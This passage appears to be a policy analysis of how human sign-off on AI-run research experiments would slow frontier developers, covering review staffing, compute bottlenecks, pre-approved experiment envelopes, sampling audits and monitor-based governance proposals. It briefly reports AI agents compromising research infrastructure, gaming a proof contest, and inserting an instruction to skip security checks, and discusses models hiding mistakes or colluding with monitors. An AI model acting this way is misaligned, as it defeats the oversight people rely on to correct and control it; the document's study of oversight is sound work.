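Meta shows signs of the same pressure. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the share of code changes that got a review within 24 hours fell as changes became larger and more numerous. Meta's automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, with a median review time 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. The system handles only low-risk changes, which are probably quicker to review anyway, so the comparison may overstate how much time it saves.

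A rival that lets AI review its experiments hardly has to wait. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI reviewers typically began within one to five minutes on public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The wait is similar for a well-staffed human team during the day, but AI reviewers are also available at night and on weekends.

Combining requests would reduce the number of decisions but lower their quality. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that large changes overwhelm reviewers, who then find fewer defects and make less useful comments. AI may already be adding to this problem. At the company with the order to double output, pull requests labelled as AI-written changed about 56% more lines than comparable ones by the same authors.

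### Compared with one sign-off per generation

Suppose a new generation takes 120 days and reviewing it takes twenty people two weeks. Approving every experiment would require far more decisions, but the difference in working time would be smaller.

| | Decisions per generation | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off per generation | 1 | 1,600 |
| Sign-off per experiment, 200 a day | 24,000 | 12,000 |
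| Sign-off per experiment, 2,000 a day | 240,000 | 120,000 |

Sign-off on every experiment needs 10,000 to 100,000 times as many decisions, but only about 10 to 100 times as much review time. Paying 175 reviewers would cost a frontier company little compared with its chips. It would be much harder to find 175 people who understand the experiments and wouldn't be more useful doing research.

The difference in delay could be anywhere from nothing to about two orders of magnitude. In the simulations by Lifland, repeated waits of 14 to 90 days delayed TED-AI by between four weeks and five months. For sign-off per experiment, the earlier table of weekly experiments gives a rough upper limit, because it allows no other work during a review. For every year of research by the rival, the bound developer needs an extra:

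- 11 days if experiments take a day and reviewers work around the clock
- five months if experiments take a day and reviewers keep office hours
- nine months if experiments take an hour and reviewers work around the clock
- more than five years if experiments take an hour and reviewers keep office hours

Working on other projects during reviews would shorten these delays, possibly by a lot. But all four estimates assume that the company has enough reviewers. If it can review only a tenth as many experiments as its rival runs, and the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of experiments, it would need more than three years to match one year of the rival's research, even if its chips were never idle.

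### Approval without reading

A company under this much pressure could easily start approving requests without reading them. If 2,000 requests a day go to a team large enough for 200, each gets three minutes instead of 30. Reviewers will also find it hard to stay attentive because most requests will be harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 is dangerous. At 200 requests a day, a dangerous one arrives about every 50 days, and each member of a team of 17 or 18 sees one about every two and a half years. Every request a reviewer delays, however, holds up a colleague.

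The rise in silent approvals that He and colleagues found is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. After human review declined, the company didn't reverse code changes more often, and the rate of later fixes didn't rise. The automated reviewers may have caught the problems, there may have been few to catch, or these measures may have been too coarse to show the harm. The measures would also reveal little about the risks that sign-off on successor training is meant to address, since a model that learns to hide its mistakes may not cause a bug that anyone notices.

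The decline in human review also didn't show up in the company's own target, which counted merged pull requests and so reflected only the faster output. An AI developer could likewise report that a person had signed off on every experiment without revealing how many of them anyone had read.

Approving requests without reading them would leave most of the delay in place. If each approval takes one minute, six full-time reviewers could handle 2,000 requests a day, seven days a week. But if they keep office hours, a chain of one-hour experiments completes only 40 a week instead of 168. The developer remains about four times slower than its rival and gets almost no scrutiny. A signature records who was responsible, which may make some people more careful, but a log of the agents' actions could provide much of the same information without stopping work.

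Supporters of human control can answer that people needn't approve every experiment. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers a human bottleneck essential for remaining in control, but argues that people don't have to be involved in every task if the process has enough points for oversight. One way to do this, besides advance approval and spot checks, is to require a person's approval only for experiments above a set size, measured for example by computing power. If only one experiment in a hundred exceeded the limit, 2,000 requests a day would become 20, and two full-time reviewers could spend half an hour on each. Large experiments also tend to run longer, so a wait of several hours matters less.

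But size is an imperfect guide to danger. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In such a case, what agents can access may matter more than how much computing power they use, and a limit based on size alone would not account for access.

A size limit would also encourage the company to do more work just below it. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August, when it restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, in which models learn from rewards, the number of chips allocated to Astra fell by 59% over the following week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. With a size limit, a developer could keep most of its chips busy on experiments that need no approval. How much progress it lost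 would depend on how much it could learn from those smaller experiments.

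## Do compute, data and training time already slow research more than review would?

People who expect sign-off to put developers at little disadvantage often point out that AI research is slow for other reasons. Experiments need chips, models need data, and a large training run takes months. Even if these limits take more time than review, it doesn't follow that review would add no delay.

Review slows research unless it happens while the company is already waiting for something else, such as compute, data or a training run. Suppose a company has settled the recipe for a training run, but its new cluster won't be ready for 30 days. A ten-day review of the run can finish during that wait and add no delay. Now suppose a training run takes 90 days, and a ten-day review follows before anyone may use the model. Training takes nine times as long as the review, but the company still gets its model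 ten days later than a rival that skips the review.

A shortage of chips differs from a cluster under construction because a company short of chips still runs experiments all day, only fewer than it would like. If approved experiments keep the chips busy while others wait for a decision, review wastes no computing time. Review can still slow research if the best experiments are among those waiting, or if a waiting period keeps the newest model from designing experiments. The loss then depends on the extent to which better thinking can make up for a lack of chips.

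### Can better thinking replace chips?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

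$K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is research labour (human or AI), $\gamma$ is the weight of compute, and $F$ is the resulting research effort. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$%. If $\sigma$ is 1 or above, adding labour can speed up research without limit, but if $\sigma$ is below 1, labour can speed it up only to a ceiling that rises only with more compute.

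The table applies the formula to two developers with the same fixed compute, weighting compute and labour equally. The unrestricted rival has 100 times today's research labour, while the bound developer has 50 times because its agents run on older models.

| Elasticity | Highest possible speed-up from labour alone | Rival's speed-up | Bound developer's loss of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 1% |
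| 0.7 | 6 times | 4 times | 10% |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 6 times | 19% |
| 1 | No limit | 10 times | 29% |
| 2.58 | No limit | 35 times | 47% |

A developer with half its rival's labour barely falls behind if chips are a hard limit, but falls behind almost in proportion if labour replaces chips easily.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, $\sigma$, from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and the companies' compute per employee grew by a larger factor than the relative price fell. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute one for the other.

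But frontier models also grew, and researchers may learn less and less about what works at the frontier from tests on a model of fixed size. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

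The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the figures for research compute are largely guesswork. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly off. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

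### The dispute over a ceiling

Before these estimates existed, Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that complementarity of that strength would soon stop software progress from accelerating itself. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that an elasticity of 0.7 implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace, however many superintelligent researchers a company has. Davidson considers any ceiling below ten times implausible, because such researchers could improve every part of the process, run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

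Davidson also doubts that manufacturing studies are a good guide to AI research. They typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, which has no close parallel in manufacturing.

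A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and their number doesn't grow with efficiency. Davidson responds that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a good argument against a very low elasticity, but it is less decisive against a moderate one, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, small experiments probably miss some of the gains.

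Davidson's range corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a chip shortage would make little difference until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude, and would then slow progress a great deal. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

Compute can also stop the feedback loop even without a hard ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If only labour grows, the returns to research ($r$) fall by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates of $r$ below 1. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams to see how much the budget matters, an experiment that only a company with many chips could run on a useful scale.

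*TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments. It uses a compute multiplier, which expresses an improvement as the equivalent amount of extra computing power. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 achieved higher multipliers when it did more thinking. In one setting, the agent had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it finished or the agent had written 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). These results are direct evidence that thinking can replace some experiments, at least on the benchmark's tasks. They also suggest that an agent could use time spent waiting for approval to analyse old results or refine its next proposal.

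Running AI agents also takes compute, however. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can therefore be short of compute for experiments partly because its agents are using it.

### A company with less time

A thought experiment about three companies is meant to show that the speed of labour matters a great deal. The normal company resembles a future frontier developer. The slow company has the same total compute but only a fiftieth of the time to use it. It also has a fifth of the staff, none better than the normal company's median employee. The automated company's researchers are all world-class, and they are 50 times as numerous and 50 times as fast as the normal company's.

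It seems obvious that the slow company would achieve far less than the normal one, even with the same total compute. The thought experiment's author guesses that the normal company would match the slow company's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. If moving from slow to normal multiplies progress by ten, moving from normal to automated should have a similar effect, and the author's best guess is a factor of about 20. Anyone who expects limited compute to hold the automated company back has to explain why extra labour would happen to stop helping at today's balance of labour and compute.

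One possible answer is that companies have adapted to their current balance of resources. An ordinary pretraining run takes longer than a week, so a company that suddenly had only a week couldn't finish one. If the industry had always worked under that limit, it would have developed shorter runs on more chips and automated much more of its testing. The slow company would still do worse than the normal one, but perhaps not ten times worse. A large automated workforce would also duplicate some work, much as a thousand research groups might keep finding the same 20 ideas.

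A developer that has to wait for approval is like the slow company, but to a lesser degree. It can have as many chips as its rival and keep them equally busy, but it completes fewer consecutive steps a year. If the thought experiment is even roughly right, the developer could fall behind even with equal compute.

### How much difference does compute make?

Economic models of AI research often assume that doubling compute less than doubles the pace of progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. A compute shortage slows progress more if it also reduces the compute for running agents and training the final model.

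Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model cut all three uses by a factor of ten and froze them there. Takeoff then took about six times as long as it did with compute frozen at its original level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress fell tenfold at first, then partly recovered, because software kept improving and raised the value of each remaining computation. In the simplified mathematics behind the result, the slowdown is

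$$N = \left(e \cdot 10^{b}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+b}}$$

where $e$ is the factor by which research effort falls and $b$ measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. If improvements don't get harder, only the lost research effort matters. If they get harder very fast, software can't make up for any of the missing chips, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. Much of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important input, how strongly that progress depends on experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

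Larsen and Dean consider a smaller cut. In their example of how a company might now divide its compute, capabilities research takes 64%. They estimate that capping this share at 15%, a more than fourfold cut, would cause a year's delay. The simulations' results are similar. If the slowdown follows a power law between no cut and a tenfold cut, a fourfold cut makes takeoff about three times as long, or eighteen months instead of six. Both estimates reflect the AI Futures Project's view of how research works, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

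By a rough estimate from the same power law, halving a company's research compute would lengthen takeoff by about as much as the 60 to 90 day wait in Lifland's simulations, and losing roughly a fifth of it would match the 14-day wait. On these numbers, having a tenth as many chips as a well-supplied competitor would slow a company much more than any of the proposed waits.

Waiting for approval can still slow research when compute is scarce. In the AI Futures Model, compute for experiments is the main limit on research during takeoff, yet a 60 to 90 day wait causes a delay of several months. A newer AI chooses better experiments, so it gets more out of the same chips. A developer that has to keep using an older AI while it waits loses that gain, even if its chips are always busy.

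The delay disappears only if labour doesn't matter at all. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes roughly that assumption. In its model, algorithms improve only through experiment compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizons of AI agents do too. The paper applies the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

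Under that model, keeping a new AI out of research wouldn't slow progress, because better researchers wouldn't speed it up. A review would slow progress only if it left chips idle. The evidence for this view is limited. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizons rose with training compute nearly as predicted, but this tests how compute affects a finished model, not whether labour helps find better algorithms. METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute also fits this view poorly, unless experiment compute grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects.

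Researchers still disagree about how much compute limits research. Ege Erdil, who has published estimates of the returns to AI research, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Under both views, a developer that needs human approval faces a substantial chance that research labour will matter a great deal within a few years.

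### Data and slow feedback

Data limits some kinds of progress much more than others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around both problems by letting models attempt tasks and learn from whether a computer accepts the answer. Other fields lack such automatic checks. If a model proposes a biological mechanism, someone may have to spend weeks in a laboratory testing it.

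When feedback takes that long, review can usually happen at the same time. If a laboratory needs six weeks to produce the data for a training run, a reviewer can examine the plan for the run during those weeks. If the review has to come first, a one-day decision adds only about 2% to a six-week study.

AI research gives faster feedback than most fields because an agent can change a training method, run a small test and see the result within hours. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag for lack of data. Data shortages would then slow the race to build a better all-round product, but would do little to slow work on algorithms, the part of successor training where sign-off would interrupt the most work.

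Quick results are not always reliable, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change has improved a model. An idea that works in a two-hour test may fail in a larger model months later. If developers must run larger, slower tests before they can trust a result, each reviewer's decision takes up a smaller share of the total time. The start of a larger test is also a natural point for a sign-off, since the company is about to commit many more chips to an idea it has already tried on a small scale.

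### Training runs and data centres

A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Reviewers can use that time to assess what the company plans to do afterwards, such as testing the model or assigning it experiments, without adding delay. A decision that depends on the finished model has to wait until training ends, so a 14-day review at that point lengthens a 90-day cycle by 16%.

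The percentage grows if runs get shorter. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could avoid long runs by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. If better methods cut the run to 30 days, the same review adds 47%. If most progress comes from two-week updates to an existing model, reviewing each update doubles the cycle, unless developers work on the next update during the review. Long training runs limit the pace of research, so a rival that needs no approval has a strong reason to shorten them.

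Building more computing capacity takes far longer than training or review. Epoch AI estimated in about 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power supply takes two to three, and a factory for advanced chips takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and use. Epoch AI's best guess was that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Some projects go much faster, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which was finished in 122 days.

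Companies build data centres while they train successor models, and a rule that covers only experiments and training runs wouldn't delay construction. A developer bound by the rule would get its chips as soon as its rival would. If the next model can't start training until a new data centre opens, the company has months to get the run approved. But construction time does little to offset delays from reviewing daily experiments or a model's use in research, since both go ahead on chips the company already owns.

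So a slow build-out can have opposite effects on the two forms of sign-off. It gives reviewers plenty of time to decide on a giant training run. But it also makes existing chips more valuable, along with any model that can choose experiments well, so a rule that holds back such a model may put a developer at a greater competitive disadvantage.

### When cheaper experiments expose the reviewer

If people must approve each experiment, a shortage of chips helps by limiting how many decisions reviewers have to make. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 500 of them for a day. The company can run 200 experiments a day. Its agents may generate 2,000 ideas, but reviewers need to see only those with a realistic chance of being run. About 18 full-time reviewers can keep up with that, and if someone is always on duty, a 45-minute decision adds 3% to a day-long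 experiment.

Now suppose better algorithms cut the compute each experiment needs by nine-tenths, so each occupies 500 chips for 2.4 hours. The company can run 2,000 experiments a day and needs 175 reviewers. Each decision still takes 45 minutes, but that now adds 31% to each step in a chain of experiments. If the company keeps its 18 reviewers, review limits it to a tenth of the experiments it could run, and chips sit idle unless it finds other work for them.

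Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year. If experiments benefit equally and stay the same size, a tenfold saving would take between one year and a little over two, though automated research could shorten that.

However, a company might use more efficient algorithms mainly to run larger experiments rather than shorter ones, because tests may have to grow with the largest models to remain informative. Experiments would then stay few, long and expensive, and an hour of human attention would remain a small part of each.

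Both disputes therefore depend partly on whether small experiments predict what works at full scale. If they do, chips limit automated research less, and reviewers face many short experiments. Otherwise, chips limit it more, and reviewers face fewer, longer experiments. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion should thus expect sign-off on each experiment to add fairly little delay, provided that reviewers are available around the clock. Someone who expects software to improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips should expect sign-off to slow research substantially.

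## Can approval be arranged so that research seldom waits for it?

A developer whose agents propose 2,000 short experiments a day doesn't have to send each one to a person. A reviewer can instead approve a set of limits in advance, known as an experiment envelope, and let agents run anything that stays inside it. This works in four steps:

1. The developer proposes limits for a line of research and explains why work within them is safe.
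2. A named person approves, narrows or rejects the limits.
3. Software compares each proposed experiment with the limits. Experiments inside them start at once, and the rest wait for sign-off.
4. Reviewers check some of the permitted experiments while they run or afterwards, and can stop them or undo their effects.

The simplest envelope limits only size, so it doesn't control what agents can access or change. A fuller one needs several limits, and reviewers get more requests with each limit added.

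### An example envelope

Suppose each of the 2,000 daily requests would take 30 minutes to review, and a reviewer approves the limits below. The shares in the last column are invented, because frontier developers don't publish the figures needed to estimate them.

| Limit | What agents may do without sign-off | Proposals over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Use up to 12,000 chip-hours per experiment | 2% |
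| Model size | Train models up to a hundredth of the size of the company's largest | 1% |
| Data | Use datasets that a reviewer has already approved | 3% |
| Permitted changes | Change anything except the tests, the monitoring, and the agents' own instructions and access | 4% |

If the same proposals tend to break several limits, as few as 4% of requests fall outside the envelope. If no proposal breaks more than one, 10% do. So 80 to 200 requests a day must wait for a reviewer. Checking a random 1% of permitted experiments adds 18 or 19 a day. In total, 5% to 11% of requests reach a person, and the company needs roughly 9 to 19 full-time reviewers instead of 175.

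If experiments within set limits can run without individual approval, most no longer wait, but a chain of dependent experiments can still stall. Sooner or later, often at night, an agent proposes something outside the limits, and the chain stops until morning or Monday. With reviewers working office hours, a chain of one-hour experiments completes roughly 75 to 105 a week, compared with 25 if every experiment needs approval and 168 if none does. With reviewers on duty around the clock, it completes 156 to 163.

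Agents can lose less time to these waits by running permitted experiments in the meantime or by asking for approval early. An agent that is five hours into a six-hour experiment can submit the follow-up it expects to need, and a decision that takes 45 minutes will arrive before the result. If the result could call for either of two follow-ups, the agent can submit both, which doubles the review work. Asking early is less useful for one-hour experiments, because the agent would have to ask in the first 15 minutes, when it knows little about the outcome.

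### Checking a sample afterwards

Asynchronous review, which happens while the work continues, delays nothing unless the reviewer finds a problem. Its weakness is what it misses. If a share $f$ of experiments has some fault, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one case is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With 18 random checks a day, reviewers have a 60% chance on the first day of catching a fault that affects 5% of experiments, and a 94% chance within three days. But if only one experiment in 10,000 is dangerous, they need about 23,000 checks, or three and a half years, for a 90% chance of finding one. Because random checks are poor at finding rare dangers, reviewers have to rely on warning signs for those, as Anthropic does when its monitors pass the most urgent transcripts to a person.

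Even a well-chosen sample can be reviewed too late. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference in which Google DeepMind researchers placed a hundred AI agents. One agent discovered how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards. A reviewer who looks at yesterday's experiments can still delete a model or undo a code change, but can't recover a model that has leaked out of the company. Software therefore needs to be able to stop an experiment immediately, even if a person later decides what to do.

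### Advance approval for medical devices and reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves changes to AI medical devices in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

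*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training and show that it did no worse than the old version in different groups of patients.

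The time saved can be considerable. AI devices on the FDA's most common route took a median of 151 days from application to clearance in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). The consultancy Innolitics gives a median of 142 days for 2025 in its *2025 Year in Review*. These figures include new devices, so they are only a rough guide to the wait that a plan avoids. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, notes that even changes within a plan's authorised scope still need controlled validation.

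Few manufacturers use the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers could not identify why most manufacturers go without one. Almarie and colleagues count 28 of 168 in 2024, and Innolitics counts 30 of 295 in 2025. These two annual counts add up to more than the three-year total, so the sources must differ in which devices or plans they include, but in all three counts most devices have no plan.

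One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can predict when applying for approval. Makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict them, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses similar plans for Europe. A plan also doesn't give what a review of AI biosensors calls "blanket permission for autonomous learning", or permission to replace the model without restriction.

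This limitation matters more in AI research, where experiments are often meant to try something nobody had thought of a month earlier. An envelope for research would have to limit an experiment's resources and access instead of listing the changes it may test. The FDA's test of success also fits AI research poorly. A medical update passes if it does the same job at least as well as before, but a successful AI experiment leads to a more capable system, which is what supporters of sign-off worry about.

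US nuclear regulation is a closer match. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* allows a reactor's operator to modify it, or to run experiments that its safety report doesn't describe, without prior approval in many cases. The operator needs approval if the step would change the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria. Some of the criteria are met if the step would make an accident already covered by the safety report more than minimally likelier or worse. Another is met if the step could create a different type of accident from those the report covers. If approval isn't needed, the operator records the reasons in writing, goes ahead, and sends the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

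An AI developer could copy this arrangement of limits, records and periodic reports. But staff couldn't write a separate justification for each of 2,000 experiments a day, so software would have to apply the criteria. It could easily check a limit on chip-hours, but a criterion like "a different type of accident" would be very hard to check, especially since AI developers have no agreed list of accidents to compare with.

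Europe's AI Act also exempts some changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them beforehand. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. For AI research, the level of detail would largely determine how much the approval requirement slows the work. A very precise definition would send most new ideas to a reviewer, while a vague one would let nearly everything through.

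### When outsiders approve software changes

The best evidence on how approval affects speed comes from ordinary software development. The DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme studies how organisations develop and release software. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team slows delivery, and that DORA found no evidence that such approval lowers the share of changes that fail. *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, from Team Topologies, reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim describe the same pattern and consider external approval worse than no approval process.

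These are correlations, and some organisations may have been performing badly before they set up an approval board. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals when they have stability problems. It also offers a plausible explanation of how slow approval could make performance worse. Teams release larger batches of changes less often, and a large batch does more damage when something goes wrong.

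DORA recommends having colleagues review each change during development, using automated tests to catch errors early, and giving extra scrutiny only to high-risk changes. An experiment envelope follows the same principle. The finding about speed probably applies to AI research too, at least when reviewers are far from the work and need time to understand it.

The finding about failures is a weaker guide to AI training. A bad software change often causes a visible fault soon after release, but a flaw in an AI's training may stay hidden for months, and an AI, unlike ordinary software, might try to deceive its reviewers. DORA's alternative also depends on colleagues reading changes carefully, which seems to be getting rarer. In public AI projects on GitHub, Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. For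 changes with signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36% of its early-2024 level.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits to detect this loss of understanding without reviewing everything. Independent auditors work inside the company and follow its code changes, experiments and training plans. They choose a piece of this work, partly at random and partly because of warning signs. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to prepare.

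At the meeting, which lasts up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. Each important aspect must have at least one person who can answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands.

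If the team fails, the company must pause that work and the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90. The audits can therefore show that a company is losing its understanding of its own research, but they could miss a single dangerous experiment.

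Audits take little staff time, and research continues during them. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with about 22 audits, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. At that rate, audits over a 120-day generation would take about 1,500 hours, an eighth of the time needed to review 200 experiments a day.

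Staff would probably spend much more time on understanding the work well enough to pass the audits. If that took each researcher one hour of an eight-hour day, progress would slow by about 7% under Tadepalli's equation, assuming people are the only source of labour. A failed audit could slow progress more, because if a team didn't understand a change that had already gone into the next model, the company would have to hold back that model until they did. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits have no real-world record yet, so nobody knows how often teams would fail.

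### Proposals for self-improving AI

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, combines an envelope of pre-approved operations with human sign-off for each generation. The research AI would act through a single gateway, ordinary software that allows only those operations and records each one. Before a project begins, human researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work would then run at full speed. Changes that are harder to reverse, such as changes to the next model's training or tests, would need a written case and human sign-off, as would creating a successor model or putting it into service.

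An AI monitor from the same company as the research model checks every action before it happens. A second monitor, from a different company, must approve all non-routine actions and checks a sample of the routine ones, because the first might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. Either monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on an external panel can release it. Ginns and colleagues examined five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments, and concluded that this arrangement would stop three of them before they took effect.

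They describe no test of how much the system would slow research. Most of the delay would come from the written cases, the sign-off on each successor and the freezes. Anthropic's monitor, which blocked nearly 700 agent decisions a day in August, gives some idea of how many freezes there might be. If each block had frozen a run, and a panel member had taken ten minutes to release it, the panel would have had about 115 hours of work a day. Blocking a single action causes much less delay, because the agent can try something else, so a developer would want to reserve freezes for rarer and more serious alarms.

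A Chinese proposal, published in July in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), adjusts the rules to how much of the research AI does. It has five levels:

- Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
- AI that optimises towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
- AI that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure has restricted access to resources and must pass outside tests.
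- AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
- For full self-improvement, the proposal would ban unsupervised development and require international assessment of every experiment.

At any level, all major changes would need human approval before deployment.

The proposal doesn't estimate delays, but the first two levels would cause very little delay. The third adds however long the outside tests take, unless they can run while research continues. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, so the company would probably be at the third level now and reach the fourth if that share keeps growing. The rules would then cause longer delays just as AI was speeding up the company's research.

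### What a cheap envelope could let through

Approving an envelope of experiments in advance saves time only if most experiments fit inside it, and those might include the ones that matter most. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which one AI agent could rewrite another's instructions. Some tasks involved websites whose certificates failed a standard security check, so the first agent added an instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tasks without this certificate problem.

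The example envelope would have caught that change, because agents can't change their own instructions without sign-off. A limit on compute or model size would have missed it, because the change was only a line of text. The envelope's exclusions may therefore matter more for safety than its size limits, but every exclusion adds review work. If the excluded changes covered 20% of proposals instead of 4%, at least 400 requests a day would need sign-off, enough work for 35 full-time reviewers.

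Many small permitted changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose the envelope allows any change that improves training efficiency by no more than 1%. Seventy 1% gains would double efficiency. If software progress currently doubles efficiency every 4.5 months, the rate Chan and colleagues use, the developer could keep up that pace without leaving the envelope by making only one 1% gain every two days.

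A cumulative limit closes this gap. It could, for instance, require a new sign-off whenever total efficiency has risen 10% since the last one. At the same pace, the developer would need a sign-off every 19 days. If the developer submits its request when the gain reaches 8%, the reviewer has more than three days to decide before research has to stop.

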